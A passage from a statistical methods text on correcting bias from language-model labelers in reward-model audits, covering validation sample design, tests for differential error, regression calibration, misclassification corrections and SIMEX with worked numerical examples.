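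Choosing the most accurate labeler doesn't solve the problem. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a medical study with a true treatment effect of 1.0. Labels with 85% accuracy and random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other sets of labels were about 94% accurate, but one missed more cases among treated patients and gave 0.37, while the other missed more among untreated patients and gave 1.43. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a simulation in which 90% accurate labels produced a bias of about 30% and the 95% confidence intervals contained the truth only about 40% of the time. In both simulations the labels were the outcome, while in an audit the errors are in the features. Accuracy is still not enough to choose a labeler for an audit, because the added bias depends on which responses the labeler gets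 wrong.

Ludwig and colleagues show how much an estimate can depend on the labeler when the labels are used as features. They had five GPT models, the newest of which were GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, label financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news for a company. They gave each model nine prompts, which differed in details such as the reply format or an instruction to think step by step. For each combination of model and prompt, they regressed the company's later stock returns on the labels, controlling for earlier returns and the model's rating of how large the news was.

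For ten-day returns, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the coefficient across the combinations were −1.58 and 1.19 for good news, and −0.13 and 2.51 for bad news. The average ten-day return was 0.59 in the same units. A researcher could therefore have reported that good news predicts higher returns or lower ones, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt.

The headlines had no human labels, so we can't tell from the spread which estimate is closest to the truth. The spread also doesn't prove that the labeling errors followed the returns. Each regression contained several mislabeled variables, so random errors could have produced some of the spread, even the changes of sign.

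An auditor can easily rerun a reward-model regression with a different labeler and prompt. If the coefficient on flattery changes sign, the labels are too unreliable to support a claim about flattery. Even if the coefficient stays the same, the labelers may share a consistent error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that agreement between labelers can't reveal an error they share.

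### Testing for differential error

To test for differential error directly, the auditor needs a validation sample. The test is a regression of the automatic label on the reference label and the reward:

W = a + b · X + c · r + remainder

The regression should also include the reference labels of the other features in the audit. If the audit compares responses within pairs, the test should use differences within pairs too. If the error is nondifferential, c is zero, because the reward doesn't help predict the automatic label once the true features are known. For yes-or-no labels, TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest a likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether adding the outcome makes a model of the automatic labels fit significantly better.

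The labeler never sees the reward, so a nonzero c means something in the text affects both the reward and the labeler's errors. In the example with a false coefficient of 0.29, c is cov(U, e) / var(e) = 0.49 / 4 = 0.12. Each extra point of reward goes with a label 0.12 higher than the reference label would predict. Multiplying c by var(e) / var(W) gives the added bias, 0.29.

A non-significant result may only mean that the sample was too small. With 200 validated responses, the test would almost always detect the correlation of 0.3 in the example, but it would detect a correlation of 0.1 only about 29% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 780 responses. A correlation of 0.1 still adds a false effect of 0.10, about 14 standard errors from zero in an audit of 50,000 responses. The validation sample can therefore miss a bias that looks highly significant in the full audit.

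Reporting the range of bias that the test can't rule out is more informative. If 200 responses give an estimated correlation of 0.05, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.19. In the example, the false coefficient could be anywhere in the same range, so the auditor shouldn't interpret a flattery coefficient of 0.15 as a preference for flattery. The range is wider for rare features. In a random sample of 200 responses, 10% of them flattering, the labeler from the earlier examples would make about 13 mistakes, and the test would depend on the rewards of those 13 responses.

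A reassuring result also applies only to the reward model the auditor tested. A labeler that overrates polished answers causes no differential error when the reward model's scores don't depend on polish, but the same labels would mislead an audit of a model that rewards polish. The auditor can reuse the reference labels for each new reward model, but has to run the test again. The result also affects which correction to use, because several methods assume nondifferential error.

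The test can't detect an error that the human coders share with the labeler. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), length influences human judgments of quality, and human annotators reward sycophantic responses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that rich formatting influences both people and language models. If the coders and the labeler both call polished answers helpful, W and X will agree on those answers, and c can be zero even though both labels are wrong. The coefficient will then describe what the coders call helpful, which includes polish.

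Random mistakes by the coders can have the opposite effect and make c positive even when the labeler's errors are unrelated to the reward. Suppose helpfulness adds 1 point per standard deviation and the reference labels have a reliability of 0.8. The automatic label and the reward both contain information about true helpfulness that the reference label lacks, so a correlation of about 0.10 remains between them. Mistakes in the human preferences could have produced SEAL's agreement rates in the same way. Averaging the labels of several independent coders would shrink this false signal, but a correlation caused by the labeler's bias toward polish would remain.

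## How should the human-checked sample be drawn, and how large must it be?

An auditor needs human-checked responses to estimate an attenuation factor and to test whether labeling errors vary with the reward. Human coding costs far more than automatic labeling, so auditors usually check only a few hundred responses out of many thousands. The way they choose the sample can matter as much as its size. For a feature found in 1% of responses, 500 responses drawn one way give the corrected coefficient to within roughly a third, while 500 drawn another way leave it almost unknown.

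### Borrowed error rates

The cheapest option is *external* validation, which uses the labeler's error rates from another dataset, whereas *internal* validation measures them on responses from the audit itself.

PPVs and NPVs borrowed from another dataset give the wrong correction when the feature is more or less common there. The labeler from the earlier examples has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. On a benchmark where half the responses flatter, its PPV and NPV give an attenuation factor of 0.767. If only 10% of the auditor's responses flatter, the naive estimate is 1.23, and dividing by 0.767 gives 1.61 instead of the true 2. With 1% flattery, the corrected estimate would be 0.36. *Validation of algorithms in studies based on routinely collected health data* (Ehrenstein, Hellfritzsch and colleagues) gives the same warning about medical records, where a PPV measured in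 a setting where a condition is common is too high for settings where the condition is rare.

Sensitivity and specificity carry over better. From these and the share of responses that the labeler marks, an auditor can work out how common the feature is:

prevalence = (share marked + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.10

The PPV and NPV then follow. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this formula can remain unbiased when the checked data and the new data differ in composition, while other corrections become biased.

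But specificity also depends on which unflattering responses a dataset contains. A labeler may well mark encouragement as flattery, but it will rarely mark a recipe. Suppose the specificity is 0.95 on the benchmark but 0.90 in the audit. The labeler then marks 17% of the audit's responses, and an auditor who uses the benchmark's specificity in the formula gets a prevalence of 16% instead of 10%. The auditor calculates an attenuation factor of 0.71 instead of 0.45, and reports a corrected effect of 1.25 instead of 2. TeBlunthuis and colleagues note that Perspective, a toxicity classifier built for social media comments, performs much worse on news data.

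An auditor who draws the human-checked sample at random from the responses being audited doesn't have to assume that error rates from other data apply to them. Medical researchers often struggle to get such a sample, because the better measurement may require something like an MRI scan. An auditor already has the text and exact reward of every response, and so can also use the sample to test for differential error.

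### Known probabilities

An internal sample can still mislead if the auditor chooses it for convenience. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes how researchers commonly compare a language model with experts on a convenience sample, seldom justifying its size, and then discard the expert ratings after finding acceptable agreement.

Suppose coders check only short responses because they are quicker to read. Half of all responses are short, and 10% of both short and long responses contain flattery. Sensitivity is 0.80 for both, but specificity is 0.98 for short responses and 0.92 for long ones. The attenuation factor is then 0.79 for the short responses but 0.62 for the whole dataset. Correcting with 0.79 gives an effect of 1.55 when the true effect is 2, and checking more short responses won't remove this bias.

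The auditor can still select short responses more often, as long as every response has a known, nonzero chance of selection. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) makes this the central requirement of its correction method. The auditor then weights each checked response by 1 divided by its probability of selection, so that the checked responses also represent the unchecked ones.

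*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) applies this design to documents from race-blind charging, where redaction removes details that could reveal a person's race. A language model had assessed 4,879 documents, and the researchers could have a person review about 100. They gave each document under 250 words a 3.84% chance of selection and each longer one a 0.715% chance, which produced 78 short and 25 long documents. Each sampled long document therefore represents about 140 documents, and each sampled short one about 26.

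### The size calculation

With one yes-or-no feature and nondifferential error, the attenuation factor is PPV + NPV − 1. The auditor estimates the PPV from n₁ checked responses that the labeler marked, and the NPV from n₀ that it did not mark. Both are proportions, so the standard binomial formula gives

standard error = √[ PPV(1 − PPV) / n₁ + NPV(1 − NPV) / n₀ ]

A simple random sample of 500 responses, 10% of them flattering, contains about 62.5 marked and 437.5 unmarked responses. The PPV is 0.640 and the NPV is 0.977, so

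√[ 0.640 × 0.360 / 62.5 + 0.977 × 0.023 / 437.5 ] = √[ 0.00369 + 0.00005 ] = 0.061

That is 10% of the factor, 0.617. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the marked responses, because there are few of them and the labeler is often wrong about them. If the auditor instead draws 250 marked and 250 unmarked responses, the standard error falls to 0.032, or 5%. The difference is larger for a rare feature:

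| Share that flatter | How the 500 are drawn | Marked / unmarked | Relative standard error | 95% interval for corrected effect (truth: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | At random | 62.5 / 437.5 | 10% | 1.7 to 2.5 |
| 10% | Half marked | 250 / 250 | 5% | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| 1% | At random | 29 / 471 | 47% | 1.0 to 26 |
| 1% | Half marked | 250 / 250 | 16% | 1.5 to 2.9 |

The intervals are for the naive estimate divided by the factor, and they leave out the naive estimate's own small error. In the third row, only about four of the 29 marked responses really flatter, so one or two more or fewer would greatly change the factor and therefore the corrected effect.

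The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. To reach a standard error of 5% for the feature found in 1% of responses, the auditor would need about 5,200 checked responses with half of them marked, or about 44,000 drawn at random. The calculation uses the number of checked responses, not their share of the dataset. Checking 5% of all responses would mean about 16,000 entries for SEAL, far more than a common feature needs, but 5% of a small dataset could be too few for a rare feature.

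At 10% prevalence, the standard error is lowest when about three-quarters of the sample is marked responses, but this lowers the relative error only to 4.6%, from 5.2% with a half-and-half split. *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification*, a study of medical records, also found that the best designs oversample the less frequent value of the error-prone variable. Since the auditor doesn't know the PPV in advance, they can use a small pilot to choose the split. Lee and colleagues start with about ten checked cases of each true label, then set the final proportions from the errors they find.

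Uneven sampling doesn't always help this much. In Kim's calculations for estimating an average human rating, checking more cases where the model is less reliable saves at most 13% of the human reviews. Her strata differ only in how well the model predicts the human ratings. Uneven sampling helps more with a rare feature because nearly all the unmarked responses are correctly labeled, and a random sample would mostly confirm labels the auditor could have guessed were right.

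Published sample sizes may also assume that the feature is common. TeBlunthuis and colleagues test corrections with 100 to 400 annotations, but in their main simulations of a mislabeled feature, half of the cases have that feature. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives formulas for studies in which a model predicts the outcome, whereas in an audit the errors are in the features.

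### Putting the weights back

Oversampling distorts most summaries of the labeler's accuracy until the auditor applies the weights. Suppose an audit has 50,000 responses, 10% of them flattering, and the labeler marks 6,250. If coders check 250 marked and 250 unmarked responses, each checked response represents 25 others in the first group and 175 in the second:

| | Marked | Unmarked | Rate from raw counts | Rate with weights |
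|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 160 | 5.7 | Sensitivity 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Not flattering | 90 | 244.3 | Specificity 0.73 | 0.95 |

The weighted sensitivity, for example, is (160 × 25) / (160 × 25 + 5.7 × 175) = 0.80. PPV and NPV can be calculated without weights here because every response with the same label had the same chance of selection.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) oversampled rare positives when checking a labeler of psychological risk factors. The labeler matched a human annotator on 92.4% of 2,959 labels, but the paper states that this figure describes the targeted sample, not the whole population. A reader who knew the selection probabilities could use the sample to estimate the agreement rate for the whole population.

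Even with the right weights, the estimate of the labeler's sensitivity can be very uncertain. At 1% prevalence, 250 unmarked responses contain about half a missed case on average. The estimated sensitivity is 1 if the human check finds none and about 0.68 if it finds one. This uncertainty hardly affects the attenuation factor, which depends mainly on the PPV, but it means the auditor can't say reliably how much flattery the labeler misses.

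Weights also matter in a regression on the checked responses alone. *Survey design and analysis considerations when utilizing misclassified sampling strata* proves that an auditor can leave them out of a regression on the true feature if the error is nondifferential. Nab, van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction*, show the bias that can result when the error is differential. In their data on 648 people, insulin resistance was 27% higher for each standard deviation of abdominal fat. They repeatedly kept the fat measurements of only 260 people and ran an unweighted regression on those. The estimate was 26% when the 260 were chosen at random, but 18% when they were the people with the largest and smallest waists. The researchers attribute the gap to errors in waist size, as a measure of fat, that were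 related to insulin resistance.

### Checking pairs

If the audit compares responses within pairs, the auditor should sample pairs and have coders check both responses. When the audit covers only one feature, only pairs whose two automatic labels differ contribute to the estimate. The auditor can score each of these pairs +1 if the coders find the feature only in the response automatically labeled as having it, −1 if they find it only in the other response, and 0 if they find it in both or neither. The average score is the attenuation factor.

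In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the labels differed in 148. About 41 of those would score +1, at most one would score −1, and the rest would score 0, which gives the factor of 0.27. A random sample of 250 pairs would include only about 37 with differing labels, so the relative standard error would be 27%. Sampling 250 pairs that all have differing labels would reduce it to about 10% and require the same 500 readings.

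In SEAL, coding 250 of the pairs with different harmlessness labels by hand would show how often the labeled difference is real. An audit with many features needs a broader sample that deliberately includes pairs that differ on each rare feature, because a random sample would contain few of them. In SEAL, 500 random entries would include only four or five that the labeler marked as breaking privacy. The auditor should also draw some pairs with matching labels, to learn which differences the labeler misses and whether its errors within a pair are correlated.

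### The coding protocol

Coders need a written codebook that defines the feature and settles borderline cases. Ludwig and colleagues suggest starting by asking how you would label the text if time and money were no constraint. The codebook also has to work for people who didn't write it. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook for political statements with which trained coders reached an agreement of 0.78 (Krippendorff's alpha). Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. Apparently, part of the definition was conveyed only in training and discussion, so it was unavailable to new coders and language models.

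Tai and Li revise a codebook on one set of documents and test it on another. They check whether each cluster of errors arose because the model broke a clear rule, the rule was unclear, or the reference label was wrong, and they rewrite only the unclear rules. An auditor can develop the labeler's prompt in the same way, but must settle on the model, prompt and settings before using the validation sample. If the auditor instead picks the prompt that scores best on that sample, its measured accuracy will be partly due to luck. For example, if 20 prompts all had a true PPV of 0.64 and their results varied independently, the best of them would show a PPV of about 0.70 on 250 marked responses. Using that PPV in the correction would give an effect of 1.83 instead of 2. Camuffo and colleagues also warn against trying prompts until the desired result appears.

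If the auditor later changes the labeler, the old error rates no longer apply, but the auditor can reuse the reference labels by running the new labeler on the same responses and computing its error rates with the original selection weights.

Coders should not see the automatic labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people assigned themes to quotes from community conversations. Those who saw a language model's suggestions adopted many of them and felt more confident, but didn't work faster. When these labels were used as the standard for evaluating the model, its measured performance rose significantly. In the 10% flattery example, if coders accepted half of the labeler's mistakes, the attenuation factor would appear to be 0.81 and the corrected effect would be 1.53.

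Automatic labels can still help if coders see them only after recording their own judgment, as in *WhoSaidIt* (2026). In its data, routine human annotation had missed about half of the cases for many labels, and the model found some of these. But if coders revisit only their disagreements with the labeler, any change they make raises agreement, and the mistakes they share with the labeler go uncorrected. They should also revisit a random sample of the agreements.

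Coders should not see the rewards or the original annotators' preferences either. A coder who knows that a response scored highly may be more likely to call it helpful, which would introduce differential error into the reference labels. Marked and unmarked responses should arrive in random order, so that coders can't infer a response's label from its batch. A second coder should independently label part of the sample, perhaps 200 responses from both groups, to measure how noisy the reference labels are.

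### What to publish

Most researchers who validate a classifier report its accuracy or its F1 score, the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity. Of 48 studies that TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed, 85% reported measures such as these, but only one corrected its results for misclassification.

No single score such as F1, accuracy or kappa is enough for a correction. The flattery labeler at 10% prevalence has a sensitivity of 0.80, a PPV of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.71. A second labeler with a sensitivity of 0.64 and a PPV of 0.80 has the same F1, but its naive estimate is 1.52, compared with 1.23 for the first. Accuracy and kappa depend on how common the feature is, so both can rise when sensitivity and specificity fall, as a constructed example in *Mind your prevalence!* shows. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends reporting error rates separately for each true class and checking how much they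 distort the final result.

When an audit covers several features, even a full table of errors for each feature leaves out how errors in one label relate to the true values of the other features. Sondhi (2026), in *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics*, proposes that data vendors publish the coefficients from regressing each true feature on all the labels together. These coefficients form the matrix that determines how effects shift between features in an audit. Vendors would also publish the residual covariances of those regressions and the inverse of the labels' cross-product matrix, so that others can calculate confidence intervals. Sondhi's correction is approximate for survival models. In a linear audit regression with nondifferential error, the matrix relationship is exact in large samples, provided the auditor estimates the matrix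 with the same within-pair comparisons as the audit.

Sondhi's proposal is for medical data, where researchers often can't share individual records. An audit of public responses can go further and publish every checked response with its pair, its automatic labels, each coder's labels, its reward and its probability of selection. It can also publish the codebook and the labeler's exact prompt. Other researchers could then score the same responses with a different reward model and test whether the labeler's errors vary with that model's rewards. They couldn't do this with only a table of error rates.

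## How do regression calibration and misclassification corrections work?

Once coders have checked a sample of responses, the auditor can use that sample to undo the bias that random label error causes. In regression calibration, the auditor replaces each automatic label with a prediction of the reference label and reruns the audit. In a misclassification correction, the auditor keeps the automatic labels and rescales the coefficients afterwards, using the labeler's error rates. Both methods assume nondifferential error. Most of the evidence on how well they work comes from epidemiology and economics.

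### Regression calibration step by step

1. In the validation sample, regress the reference label X on the automatic label W and on every other regressor in the audit, such as length.
2. Use the fitted equation to predict X for every response in the full dataset, including the checked ones.
3. Rerun the audit regression with this prediction, X̂, in place of W.
4. Bootstrap the whole procedure. Redraw the checked and unchecked responses at random, repeat steps 1 to 3 a few thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the estimates as the confidence interval.

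If the audit compares responses within pairs, every step should use within-pair differences. If the auditor checked some kinds of response more often than others, step 1 should use the selection weights.

In the earlier example with 10% flattery, step 1 gives the predictions 0.640 and 0.023, and step 3 returns 1.23 / 0.617 = 2, the true effect.

### Why it works, and why the other regressors matter

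Let Z stand for the other features, and suppose the true relationship is r = α + βX + γZ + ε. The regression in step 1 splits X into a prediction and a leftover, X = X̂ + v. Substituting this gives

r = α + βX̂ + γZ + (βv + ε)

Least squares makes v uncorrelated with W and Z, and so with X̂, which is a weighted sum of the two. Nondifferential error makes ε uncorrelated with all three. The bracketed terms are therefore uncorrelated with the regressors, so in a large sample the regression recovers β and γ. Step 1 can use ordinary linear regression even for yes-or-no labels, because the argument doesn't require X̂ to lie between 0 and 1.

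The argument breaks down if the auditor leaves Z out of step 1, because v can then be correlated with Z. In the earlier example of a false preference for length, the naive coefficients were 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.24 for length. Calibration changes them as follows:

| Prediction of helpfulness in step 1 | Helpfulness (truth: 1) | Length (truth: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 × label | 0.88 | 0.24 |
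| 0.53 × label + 0.24 × length | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the first row, the auditor has only rescaled the helpfulness label. Length still carries information about helpfulness that the prediction lacks, so the false preference for length remains.

### How much the interval widens

The corrected estimate is a ratio, and both parts of it are uncertain. Their squared relative errors approximately add up:

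(SE of corrected / corrected)² ≈ (SE of naive / naive)² + (SE of factor / factor)²

Suppose the audit covers 50,000 responses, and the part of the reward that flattery doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 2 points. The naive estimate then has a standard error of 0.028, or about 2%. The attenuation factor has a standard error of about 10% when 500 randomly chosen responses are checked, and this accounts for nearly all the uncertainty in the corrected estimate. The 95% interval is therefore still about 1.7 to 2.5. An auditor who treated the attenuation factor of 0.617 as exact would report an interval of 1.9 to 2.1.

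Automatically labeling a million more responses would leave the honest interval almost unchanged, because the uncertainty comes from the 500 checked responses. A regression using only the reference labels for those 500 would have a standard error of 0.30, compared with 0.20 for regression calibration, so the automatic labels do improve precision. They help less when the effect is large, because a 10% error in the correction factor always produces a 10% error in the estimate, which is more points when the effect is larger. At a true effect of about 3 points, the two methods would be equally precise.

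Researchers sometimes leave this uncertainty out. In political science, Fong and Tyler (2021) proposed a correction for regressions on machine-learning predictions. As Battaglia and colleagues describe such methods, the researcher regresses true labels on predicted ones in a validation sample, then uses the fitted values as the regressor in the full dataset. They call this an instrumental-variable strategy, but the steps are the same as in regression calibration. The theory behind its usual confidence intervals assumes that the validation sample is comparable in size to the full dataset. In their simulation, with 1,000 checked observations out of 25,000, the intervals were too narrow, so they contained the true value too rarely. Bootstrapping both steps together, with each sample kept at its real size, avoids this.

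A corrected interval can omit uncertainty in the reliability estimate even when it is reported as including it. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) divides a coefficient of 0.876 by an estimated reliability of 0.861 and gets 1.017, close to the 1.0 built into its synthetic data. Tribbia writes that the corrected interval, 0.915 to 1.109, reflects uncertainty in the reliability. But its limits are the uncorrected limits, 0.788 and 0.955, divided by 0.861, so the interval treats the reliability as known.

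### When the outcome is a preference

Rosner, Willett and Spiegelman (1989) developed regression calibration for logistic regression in epidemiology. They divided the naive coefficient by a slope from a validation study, a correction that is only approximate in logistic regression. Carroll and Stefanski (1990) extended the idea to a broader class of models. The correction is also only approximate when an auditor's outcome is which of two responses won, instead of a score.

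Regression calibration can misestimate win rates because the probability of winning isn't a linear function of the lead in points. Suppose each response competes against a standard unflattering one that is otherwise just as good. An unflattering response wins 50% of the time, and if flattery adds 2 points, a flattering one wins 88%. Of the responses labeled flattering, 64% really are, so the group wins 0.64 × 88% + 0.36 × 50% = 74% of the time. But regression calibration treats each of them as 64% flattering, which gives it a lead of 1.28 points and a 78% chance of winning.

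Because the marked responses win less often than the calibrated model predicts, the corrected coefficient is too small (1.67 instead of 2). For a true effect of 0.5, it would be 0.49, because the logistic curve is almost straight over such a small range. Tribbia's correction was also for a logistic model and came close to the true value, but his reliability was high. He warns that the same division may overcorrect when outcomes are more strongly nonlinear.

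An auditor who can run the reward model can easily avoid the approximation by using the difference in scores, instead of the winner, as the regression outcome. The regression is then linear, and the correction is exact in large samples. The approximation matters mainly for studies of human choices, which have no scores.

### Correcting from error rates

An auditor who has no paired labels for step 1 can use the labeler's sensitivity and specificity instead, as long as there is only a single yes-or-no feature. The formula in the previous section gives the prevalence, and the auditor can then calculate the PPV, the NPV and the attenuation factor.

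If we write p for the prevalence and q for the share marked, the whole calculation fits on one line:

factor = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) · p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)]

In the flattery example this is 0.75 × 0.0900 / 0.1094, or 0.617 as before. The estimate of the prevalence p is unreliable when flattery is rare, because most of the marked responses are then false positives and p is the small remainder after the auditor subtracts them. With 1% flattery, the same labeler marks 5.75% of responses. An auditor who assumes a specificity of 0.945 when the true value is 0.95 will calculate a prevalence of 0.34% and a corrected effect of 6.0 instead of 2. Assuming a specificity of 0.94 gives a negative prevalence. A human check of the marked responses avoids the subtraction by estimating the PPV directly.

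Dias, Motta and Aono (2025), in *Correction of estimator bias in linear regression with categorical covariates*, extend the correction to features with more than two categories, with genetic data in mind. Suppose 80% of responses contain no flattery, 10% mild flattery and 10% strong flattery, and the reward model gives 2 points for strong flattery only. If the labeler calls 30% of the strong cases mild and makes no other mistakes, the naive estimate for mild flattery is 0.46. Of every 13 responses labeled mild, 10 are mild and 3 are strong, so the auditor can write

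0.46 = (10/13) · mild + (3/13) · strong

Every response labeled strong is truly strong, so the strong effect is 2. The equation then gives a mild effect of zero, and the false finding disappears. Dias and colleagues solve such equations for all categories at once, using the error rates and the true share of each category. They also correct the intercept, which was crucial in their simulations, but a within-pair audit has no intercept.

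Their version for several features assumes that the features are uncorrelated. With helpfulness and length, that assumption would give the same wrong answer (0.88 and 0.24) as leaving length out of step 1.

### Several features at once

When features are correlated, an auditor needs the calibration matrix M, which earlier converted the true coefficients β into the naive coefficients b. Multiplying b by the inverse of M recovers the true coefficients: β = M⁻¹b.

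In the earlier example, the naive regression gave coefficients of 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.14 for length, although the true effect of length was a small penalty. The naive helpfulness coefficient is 0.53 · β₁, so β₁ = 1. The naive length coefficient is 0.24 · β₁ + β₂, so β₂ = 0.14 − 0.24 = −0.10, which recovers the penalty. In a linear regression with nondifferential error, regression calibration gives the same answer by replacing every feature with its prediction.

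The matrix is hard to invert reliably when two features almost always occur together. Suppose helpfulness and coherence have a true correlation of 0.95, and both labels have a reliability of 0.6 with independent errors. The matrix then implies

sum of naive coefficients = 0.745 × sum of true coefficients

difference between naive coefficients = 0.070 × difference between true coefficients

If only helpfulness matters, with an effect of 1, the naive coefficients are 0.41 for helpfulness and 0.34 for coherence. The correction multiplies the gap between them by about 14, along with any random error in it. In the audit of 50,000 responses, this raises the gap's standard error from about 0.015 to 0.22. The multiplier is 1/0.070, and the 0.070 is itself an estimate. Checking 500 responses would determine it only to within about a third, so a slightly different validation sample could shift much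 of the effect from helpfulness to coherence.

The sum is much more stable, because the auditor multiplies it by only 1.34. The auditor can report that responses which are both more helpful and more coherent earn about one point more, without claiming to know how much each quality contributes. A label that is almost unrelated to its feature also makes the matrix nearly singular, and then the auditor has nothing stable to report. SEAL's eloquence label may have this problem, since some labelers in its stability check gave uncorrelated answers.

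Correcting SEAL this way would require reference labels for all 15 features in both responses of each sampled pair, which is 15,000 judgments for 500 pairs. The same matrix would then correct the coefficients from before and after training.

Sondhi, who proposed publishing this matrix, works out the correction for Cox regression, the standard model for the time until an event such as death. In this setting, a language model has extracted patients' characteristics from medical records. The researcher runs the usual software on the extracted data and multiplies the resulting coefficients by the inverse of the published matrix.

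In a Cox model, some bias remains after this multiplication because the group of patients still at risk changes as others die, and so does the uncertainty about their true characteristics given the extracted ones. The remaining bias shrinks as extraction becomes more accurate, and Sondhi gives a diagnostic for whether it could matter. In his simulations, the correction removed much of the bias, and the confidence intervals contained the truth nearly as often as they should. An audit that regresses scores doesn't have this remaining bias.

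### Correcting from a false-positive rate

Battaglia and colleagues offer a correction that needs even less information. The auditor has to know only F, the share of all responses that are false positives. (Using the share of *unflattering* responses that the labeler marks, which is 5% instead of 4.5% in the flattery example, would overcorrect.) With one feature, the correction is

corrected estimate = naive estimate × (1 + F / var(W))

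A matrix version also adjusts the coefficients of the other regressors. The validation sample can be much smaller than the dataset, and the confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in F.

The formula assumes that errors are rare, that they are unrelated both to the other regressors and to the unexplained part of the outcome, and that missed cases and false positives are about equally common. All three assumptions held in the simulation described earlier, where the formula raised the naive estimate from 1.95 to 2.00 and the corrected intervals contained the truth close to 95% of the time. The flattery labeler makes too many errors for the approximation to be accurate. The formula gives 1.23 × (1 + 0.045 / 0.109) = 1.74, which removes only about two-thirds of the bias.

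Even a low false-positive rate can matter a lot when few cases are positive. In the remote-work study described earlier, Battaglia and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the posted wage on the remote label for 1.27 million US job postings. The classifier made only 39 false positives and 34 misses in a test on 4,050 human-labeled texts, but the correction still raised the average size of the coefficient across occupations from 0.226 to 0.337.

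A smaller dataset shows where such a large change comes from. Christensen and colleagues analyzed 16,315 postings for hotel and restaurant jobs in San Diego, and the classifier marked 2.4% of them as remote. A check of 1,000 postings had given an F of 0.9%, so more than a third of the marked jobs were probably not remote.

| Method | Remote coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Naive regression | 0.649 | 0.600 to 0.697 |
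| Battaglia and colleagues' formula | 0.897 | 0.668 to 1.126 |
| Bootstrap correction | 0.899 | 0.752 to 1.062 |

The naive coefficient means that remote jobs pay about 1.9 times as much as other jobs, and the corrected ones mean about 2.5 times. The corrected intervals are much wider because the 0.9% is based on only about nine false positives. With so many wrong marks, the formula's approximation also starts to become inaccurate. If the errors are random and balanced, PPV + NPV − 1 is 0.616, and dividing the naive coefficient by it gives 1.05.

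Christensen and colleagues developed the bootstrap in the last row. For each simulated dataset, they draw new error rates to account for the small size of the check. They give every posting a simulated true label and a simulated automatic label that disagree at those rates, generate wages from the true label, and run the regression on the automatic one. The difference between the resulting coefficient and the one used to generate the wages shows how far label error shifts an estimate. They then subtract that shift from the estimate from the real data. A simpler version treats the existing labels as true and adds errors to them, but it generally gets the bias wrong when the feature is related to the other regressors.

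In their simulations with 8,000 observations, a feature present in half of them, and false positives and misses each at about 0.6%, naive intervals contained the true value 15.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% for the formula's intervals and 94.5% for the bootstrap's. When only 5% of observations had the feature and the error rates were three times as high, coverage fell to 84.6% for the formula and 79.4% for the bootstrap. Auditors of rare features, such as SEAL's privacy violations, would be in this harder setting. Christensen and Hansen (2026) describe a Python package, ValidMLInference, for researchers who lack extensive validation data.

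The assumption that misses and false positives balance may not hold for language models. It is natural for a classifier trained on the kind of data it will label, and *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) found it roughly true of the remote-work classifier. On 35,618 LinkedIn postings, that classifier made about 2,700 false positives and 2,500 misses, judged against the employers' own entries. A seven-billion-parameter language model with no training on the task made about 300 false positives and 2,600 misses. With the language model's labels, Battaglia and colleagues' formula would raise the coefficient by about 14%, but the coefficient would need to rise by about 26% even if all the errors were random.

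Labelers in reward-model audits are usually language models working from a prompt alone, as in SEAL, so auditors should have coders look for missed cases as well as false positives. In Farahat's study, the misses weren't random, because the remote jobs that the language model overlooked paid more than similar ones it caught. A correction based only on error rates can't remove the resulting bias.

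## What does SIMEX add, and when does it fail?

Simulation extrapolation, or SIMEX, corrects a coefficient without the equation for the bias that regression calibration and the misclassification formulas rely on. The auditor adds more error to the labels, records how the coefficient changes, and extrapolates the trend back to zero error. *Simulation-Extrapolation Estimation in Parametric Measurement Error Models* (Cook and Stefanski, 1994) developed the method for numerical measurements with classical error. Like regression calibration, SIMEX assumes that the errors are nondifferential.

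### How the extrapolation works

1. Fit the audit regression with the automatic labels as they are.
2. Add random noise to every label, with k times the variance of the original error, and refit. Repeat this perhaps 100 times with fresh noise and average the estimates.
3. Do the same for several values of k, usually between 0 and 2, and fit a curve to the averages.
4. Extend the curve to k = −1.

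The total error variance is (1 + k) · var(U), which is zero at k = −1. Added noise can't have negative variance, so the last step has to extrapolate to k = −1.

Suppose helpfulness has a true effect of 1 and its label has a reliability of 0.6. If we scale the label's variance to 1, the true scores contribute 0.6 and the errors 0.4, so the estimate at each noise level is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 · (1 + k)) = 0.6 / (1 + 0.4k)

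| Extra noise (k) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.375 | 0.33 |

The auditor sees only the five estimates in the table, and the answer depends on which curve they draw through them:

| Curve | Estimate at k = −1 (truth: 1) |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.71 |
| Exponential | 0.79 |
| Quadratic | 0.85 |
| Rational, a / (b + k) | 1.00 |

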